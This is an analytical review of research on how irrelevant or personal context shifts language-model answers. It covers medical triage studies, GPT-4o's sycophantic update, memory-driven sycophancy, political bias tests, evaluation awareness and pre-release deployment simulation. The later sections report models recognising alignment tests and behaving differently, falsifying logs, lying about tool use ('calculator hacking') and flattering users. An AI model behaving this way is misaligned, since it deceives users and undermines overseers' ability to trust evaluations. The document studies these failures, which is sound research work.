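The shift towards advising people to manage at home may partly reflect the models' original advice. If a model tells almost everyone to see a doctor, nearly every change is towards less care, so erratic answers alone would produce this pattern. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that a similar set of models almost never advised managing at home when asked directly. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues describe their results as general brittleness and don't claim that a given edit will reliably push advice one way.

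They also tested diagnoses in 1,333 exam-style and dermatology cases. The edits lowered accuracy by an average of 7.5% when the model read the case as a single text and 7.6% when it talked to a simulated patient, so the figures don't support their conclusion that the problem is worse in conversation. The contrast with the patients' messages is larger, since overall accuracy held up there, but that was a different task.

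*The MedPerturb Dataset* is unusual in testing people, 36 medical students, on the same edited texts as the models. It reports that the students' decisions were less sensitive to tone and gender than the models'. It measures this by how well the answers to the original texts predict the answers to the edited ones. But a model that always gives the same answer scores zero on this measure, despite being perfectly consistent, because there is no variation to predict. The models almost always advised against managing at home, which would have lowered their scores, so the comparison doesn't establish that the students were more consistent. The students responded more than the models to one change, advising less care when they read a summary written by a model.

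*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) tested three newer models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and reports that they did not always rate the same symptoms as equally urgent when the patient's sex differed. A patient's sex can properly affect which diagnosis is most likely, but the symptoms in this study were meant to be equally urgent for everyone. All 630 answers concerned a single description of a persistent headache with blurred vision, so the study can't show how common the problem is.

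### Reassuring remarks and ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a product the public already uses. They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to rate the urgency of each version on a four-level scale.

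The reassuring remarks had no significant effect when only one level was right. When doctors considered two levels reasonable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers with a remark (32 of 240) and 3.3% of those without one (8 of 240). Of the 32 shifted answers, 30 were still medically acceptable.

Ramaswamy and colleagues call this anchoring, but the direction of the shifts doesn't fit that explanation well. A remark that plays down the symptoms should make the advice less urgent, but only 21 of all 40 shifts were in that direction. Even if all eight shifts without a remark were towards more urgent care, at least 11 of the 32 with a remark were too. Much of the effect could therefore be instability in borderline cases.

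The study is better known for finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 52% of its answers about emergencies. This figure comes from only two illnesses, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned the same asthma attack. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in four textbook emergencies, such as stroke. Requiring it to answer with one letter may also have contributed to the errors, since a free answer could have said when to go to hospital if things got worse. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) makes a similar argument in reply.

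### The Oxford user study

In all these tests, the researchers decided what the model would read. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, let 1,298 people in Britain decide. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten written scenarios, such as one about a student who gets a severe headache at the cinema. They then chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

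The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the last group, the controls, used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group provided 600 answers. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

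The models did better on their own than when people used them. Given the full scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using them named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group, who used their usual sources, were about as good as the model users at choosing the level of care. They were better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), even though the models could identify most of the conditions on their own. The gap between models and users was smaller for the level of care, partly because the models were not very good at choosing it. Llama 3 was right in only 48.8% of cases on its own, and its users did not do significantly worse.

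By this report's definition, this is still a laboratory study. The participants had no symptoms and earned £2.25 however well they chose. Real patients can notice a new symptom when a chatbot asks about it, and they have more reason to keep asking. But they may also be frightened or in pain, so it is hard to say whether they would do better or worse.

### Omitted facts, ignored advice and irrelevant details

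The conversations show where the right answers got lost. The table follows the share of cases in which each model named a relevant condition.

| | GPT-4o (%) | Llama 3 (%) | Command R+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |

The models' average score fell by about 26 points when participants described the symptoms themselves. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One user with gallstones, for example, did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A wrong answer to such a message may reflect the model's failure to request the missing details, but it isn't an effect of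 irrelevant context.

At least another 34 points were lost after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, because participants often left it out of their final answers. They had to choose between right and wrong suggestions and could barely tell them apart. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were right. Participants' final lists were only slightly better, at 38.7%.

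Irrelevant context appears to have played a smaller part. In two of the 30 conversations (about 7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 21%), the model focused on a detail that was not central to the case ("pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other). These two cases are the closest counterpart to the stray remarks in the exam questions. The scenarios also contained deliberately unnecessary details about the patient's life and history, but the models still named a relevant condition in nearly 95% of cases when given the full text. Ordinary irrelevant details therefore did little harm on this measure, though it is lenient because it requires only one correct condition.

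In an example from Bean and colleagues, two users described symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o: a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. The researchers present this as inconsistent advice in response to very similar messages.

But only one of the two users said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important warning sign for this kind of bleeding. If that explains the different advice, the model responded to a relevant fact that the other user had left out. (Telling someone with a severe headache and a stiff neck to lie down is dangerous either way.) The difference could also come from the wording, or from chance. A researcher could test this by sending each message many times, with and without the word "suddenly". Doing the same for all the conversations,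 by adding the missing facts to some messages and only tidying the style of others, would show how much each problem affects the advice.

### Exam scores and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues also checked whether simpler tests would have predicted these results. They picked 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with the accuracy of the people who used it. The MedQA score was higher in 56 of 60 comparisons, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. The MedQA scores were also largely uncorrelated with how users did in each scenario.

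The lack of correlation is less certain than the difference in level. Only six questions covered tinnitus and ten covered bleeding around the brain, so a single lucky answer could move an exam score by 10 to 17 points, and that much noise can hide a correlation. Three models are also too few to show whether exam scores rank models correctly. Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming conditions on its own and the best in conversation, but the conversation figures have margins of error of about 6 points, so this reversal may be chance.

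Simulated patients are a popular substitute for real ones because they are fast and nobody can be harmed. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use simple language and invent no symptoms. These simulated patients chose the right level of care in 57.3% of cases, almost exactly the models' average when working alone. They named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with 94.9% for the models alone. This drop was roughly half as large as the one with real people.

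It was much worse at showing which scenarios people would find difficult. For the level of care, the slope of real accuracy on simulated accuracy was 0.33 for GPT-4o, so when simulated patients scored 30 points higher on a scenario, real users scored only about 10 points higher on average. The slopes for the other two models were 0.31 and 0.20, and their intervals reached zero. For naming conditions, all three slopes were slightly negative and none was distinguishable from zero.

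Low slopes are partly unavoidable because in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never, while real people's averages were less extreme. But this uniformity is also a reason not to rely on simulated patients, because copies of one model describe an illness in much the same way, while real people forget different things.

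### Newer models and trials

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are far behind those now available. Newer models would probably do better on the scenarios alone, although there was little room for improvement in naming conditions. Newer models could also help users more by asking about missing symptoms and making clear which suggestion matters most, but the Oxford results can't show whether they do.

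Other researchers have since moved closer to ordinary care. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial of a chatbot developed with the community it was meant for. A trial like this can show whether a chatbot helps patients overall. To measure the effect of irrelevant context, researchers would also have to vary it, for example by correcting the spelling of a random half of patients' messages before the model reads them.

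*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (2026) examines 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, a public symptom-checking website. Users could choose between a structured questionnaire and a conversation with a language model. The comparison is useful because a questionnaire can prompt users to report symptoms they would not have thought to mention, and it leaves less room for tone and spelling to matter. However, users who chose the conversation may differ from those who chose the questionnaire, and the records contain only what users said they intended to do next, which may not be what they did.

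## Chatbots in use and tests built from real conversations

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Three days later, the company concluded that the new version was too eager to please, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on 28 April.

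OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blames the company's focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed within days and says that the new version had generally done well on fixed sets of test questions, including those about behaviour. The small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it. OpenAI released the new version because users had responded well to it.

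The A/B test was close to a field experiment, because real users were making their own requests. It still misled OpenAI, because it measured things like thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, and people often like an answer that agrees with them. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and a test that measures approval is unlikely to show that a model has learned to seek it. Enrolment in minimum payments was a similarly poor guide to debt in the British credit card trial, where enrolment fell steeply while debt hardly changed.

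The expert testers' unease looks important in hindsight, but we don't know how often testers have felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. OpenAI is the only source for the test results, and neither account gives figures.

### When a user's opinion is evidence

Agreeing with a user isn't always a mistake. Suppose someone describes a small green bird, and a model is 70% sure that it was a chiffchaff and 30% sure that it was a willow warbler. The user then says she thinks it was a willow warbler. If she is a birdwatcher who gets this right nine times out of ten, the probability of a willow warbler rises to

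(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79

and the model should change its answer. If she can't tell the two birds apart and is guessing, the probability stays at 0.3 and her opinion is irrelevant context.

Whether a user's views are relevant depends on the task as well as on the user's knowledge. A user's political views are relevant if she asks which party is closest to them, but not if she asks how much a tax would raise. Someone who asks whether he was wrong to shout at his flatmate should get an answer that depends on what the flatmate did, not on how much he wants to hear he was right. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, suggest that some reflection of a user's perspective may be helpful in personal advice but inappropriate in political discussion. To show that a model agrees too much, a researcher therefore needs questions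 whose answers don't depend on what the user thinks.

### Two weeks of a person's own conversations

Jain and his colleagues looked for such questions on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose ten posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and rewrote them as requests any student might make.

They also recruited 38 students at American colleges, who spent two weeks asking GPT-4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask a chatbot. The students sent an average of 90 queries each, and their histories averaged about 34,000 tokens. The researchers then had five models answer the ten requests with four kinds of context: no history, a synthetic history, the student's real history, or a memory profile. The synthetic history consisted of unrelated conversations of the same total length as the real one, with no details about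 the student. The memory profile summarised what the real history revealed about the student and came with an instruction to personalise the answer.

An answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels matched the majority label from three human raters on 81.5% of a sample. The table gives the share of sycophantic answers without history and the change in percentage points with each kind of context.

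| Model | No history (%) | Synthetic history | Real history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73 | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +15 | +25 | not significant |

Unrelated conversations made GPT-4.1 Mini about as agreeable as the students' own conversations did. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, they produced more than half the increase in agreeableness that the students' own conversations did. Much of the effect of a long history therefore doesn't depend on anything the user has said. The unrelated conversations made all three models more agreeable, whereas invented words changed answers to benchmark questions in both directions.

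The memory profiles had a much larger effect on some models. Claude Sonnet 4 gave sycophantic answers 36% of the time without any history. Real history added 2 percentage points, and a profile added 33. The larger increase may be due to the instruction to personalise rather than the facts in the profile, since the two always came together. GPT-5.1 started at 41% and did not change significantly with real history or a profile.

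A test without history would therefore have ranked some of these models wrongly for a product with memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sycophantic of the five without history, but adding the increase to its starting rate gives a sycophancy rate of about 75% with a memory profile, compared with about 69% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The exact figures are uncertain. They are coefficients from a regression that allows the effect to differ by gender and politics, and as Jain and colleagues write the equation, they describe only the eight participants who were neither men nor liberals. The effect did not differ significantly in the other groups, but such a small study could easily miss a difference. Llama 4 Scout produced gibberish with 55% of the synthetic histories and 38% of the real ones, so its results cover only the remaining histories.

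What users had said about themselves affected political explanations more. Student participants rated how closely explanations of ten American policy topics reflected their own views, on a scale from 1 to 4. Real user history alone did not significantly change the ratings. But when a model inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher than when it inferred nothing.

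This is weaker evidence of sycophancy than the personal advice results. The models had to explain one policy the government could adopt, so a model that picks a policy the user would like has still answered the question. Participants rated the versions with and without history differently in 48% of pairs. They never rated two versions that both lacked history, so some of these differences may come from random variation in the models' wording.

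### Neutral and charged political questions

Users also reveal their politics in how they phrase questions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports a test with about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five wordings each. On immigration, the neutral wording asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The most conservative wording states that "our country is being invaded" and asks why the military isn't making the border safer. The most liberal wording asks about "racist border militarization" and says that children are dying while seeking asylum.

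GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers of four OpenAI models, including its own, from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The grading covered five problems, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, or amplifying the user's language. Neutral and slightly slanted questions produced little or no bias, while charged ones produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions had the largest effect. The older models' worst-case scores were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower.

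The five wordings sometimes differ in content as well as tone. On family life, the neutral wording is "Are young moms happy?", while in a conservative one the user asks why young women have been "brainwashed" to believe that children are a curse. A good answer to the second has to address a claim that doesn't appear in the first. Some of the effect could therefore come from the content of the questions rather than their tone. OpenAI partly allows for this by letting a model mirror the user's tone as long as its reasoning, coverage and facts stay neutral. Anthropic has also used pairs of prompts to assess each of its models for political bias since February 2025.

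OpenAI then graded a sample of real ChatGPT responses in the same way and estimated that fewer than 0.01% showed any sign of political bias. This is consistent with the results for charged questions, because most people don't ask a chatbot about politics. Suppose that 0.5% of requests are political and 2% of those are charged, so that charged questions make up one request in 10,000. If half of the answers to charged questions are biased and no other answers are, the overall rate is 0.005%, even though someone who asks only charged questions gets a biased answer half the time.

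These shares are invented for illustration, but the average for users' names in ChatGPT also included many requests that a name could hardly affect. The two political figures also use different units. A score of 0.107 measures how biased the answers were, and doesn't mean that 10.7% of them were biased. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the figure for real traffic, because the conversations are private. That figure also depends on how many biased answers the grading model missed.

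### When the test is part of the context

A bias test can also mislead if the model recognises it as a test. A museum visitor may give more when a researcher with a clipboard stands by the donation box, and List's awareness term describes this difference. An exam-like question or an unlikely story can have the same effect on a language model. The test setting is then a form of irrelevant context, since a model should behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

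In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3 occasionally wrote "This looks like a test of alignment" in its reasoning, and that such thoughts affected how often it misbehaved. Alignment tests give a model a chance to deceive people or break rules. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that over one stretch of o3's training, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on tests of its abilities.

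The model also reasoned more about rewards, graders and oversight in general on both kinds of test, but in many of the alignment tests it misbehaved just as often or more often. In one test, which gives an incentive to falsify a log, its rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% at the end of this stretch to 0.7% when OpenAI released the model, and the share of cases in which it reasoned about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down that it suspected a test.

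Awareness of being tested can make a test result too high or too low. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has recognized that a simulation has no real consequences. A model's internal activity can also contain information about the setting that doesn't appear in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the best classifier for each model picked out the test more than 70% of the time. But tests differ from ordinary requests in format and subject, so a model could register those differences without treating the prompt as a test.

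There is evidence that recognising a test often changes a model's behaviour very little. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which stated awareness had only a limited effect on behaviour, and another of 25 models in which only five complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between settings. Recognition still makes test results less reliable for predicting behaviour in use for some models and some tests.

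### Replaying real conversations

One way to make a test hard to recognise is to use prompts that people have really sent. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had a new model write the next response. Another model then counted how often the responses showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers counted the same misbehaviours in the new model's real conversations. They used about 1.3 million conversations in all, from August 2025 to March 2026.

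When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests. It relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. These percentages measure how easily the model can recognise a test when asked, not how often it does so unprompted. It labelled every transcript from one coding benchmark as a test, yet its reasoning on that benchmark never mentioned being tested for alignment. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by the model's developer, found that Beam mentioned being tested about as often in tests as in ordinary use, except in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards. The report also warns that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

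OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for something that happens 10 times in 100,000 responses would be about 7 or 15. But some errors were much larger. The table shows selected forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
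|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do a calculation while behaving as if it had run a search. This became more common in GPT-5.4, although the replay had predicted a decrease. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

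Across the 20 behaviours, the forecasts did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. They were closer for 11 behaviours and further off for nine. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were closer in 8 of 11 cases. A developer who wants warning of a large change would value this, but can't know before release which rates will change.

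Williams and colleagues also compared replaying with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had previously made a model misbehave. Over three releases, a rate of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replaying predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the usual test in seven. Three of the usual test's six failures concerned extremist content. Its prompts produced none from any of the models, so it couldn't predict a rise or a fall. When smaller changes are included, replaying has a much narrower lead, with 20 correct predictions out of 27 against 16 for the usual test.

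Williams and his colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026, then improved their method and registered new forecasts in April, before looking at the results. After seeing the results, they corrected mistakes that had favoured their method. Their method's advantage over the usual test was not significant with the original forecasts (p = 0.13), clearly significant with the April forecasts (p = 0.006) and only just significant after the corrections (p = 0.047). They say that the last figure should not count as confirmation.

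### Where the forecasts went wrong

A replay can fail because people ask the new model different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of the real product. The researchers separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4:

forecast / actual rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / actual rate)

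All the rates on the right except the actual one come from replays with GPT-5.4. The first ratio measures the effect of the change in conversations, and the second measures how far a replay differs from real use on the same conversations. The two can partly cancel, like the terms in List's sum.

Most of the largest errors came from the second ratio. If the replay had matched the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The test therefore needed tools that behaved as they do in real use, as well as realistic prompts. That is difficult for coding agents, which may take hundreds of actions that depend on files and websites, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems would be risky, so the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had the original conversation, the code and records of earlier tool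 use, a model asked to tell real from simulated runs chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The 20 behaviours included neither sycophancy nor political bias, so these results don't show that a replay would have stopped the GPT-4o update. The closest category is probably emotional reliance, which was forecast to fall slightly but rose to two and a half times its previous rate. The researchers found that an automatic search for new kinds of misbehaviour would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. That is one success with a fairly common behaviour, and OpenAI estimates that the method can't measure behaviours that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages.

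Replays could also measure the effect of irrelevant context, which the study did not attempt. A developer could take real conversations in which users state an opinion irrelevant to their question, remove the opinion from a copy of each one, and have the model answer both versions many times. The comparison would cover the opinions users actually express, in realistic proportions.

### What outsiders can check

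All the figures for real traffic in these studies come from OpenAI, whose models also did the grading. Outside researchers can't see the conversations, but they can run a similar test on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. Forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

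Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that the public conversations worked much worse for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks. About two thirds of the conversations they used had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. WildChat is therefore a better basis for judging ordinary chat than for judging agents.

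Sheahan and Carroll also compared it with Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in wholly artificial conversations designed to bring out serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 11 models from several companies in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97. By contrast, the correlation between the short gender tests and longer writing tasks averaged only 0.12. Sheahan and Carroll are not sure why the two rankings agreed so closely. Petri may measure something that also matters in everyday use, or common faults such as made-up facts may determine much of the score on both tests. Newer models also tended to do better on both, which would produce a similar order even if the tests had little else in common.
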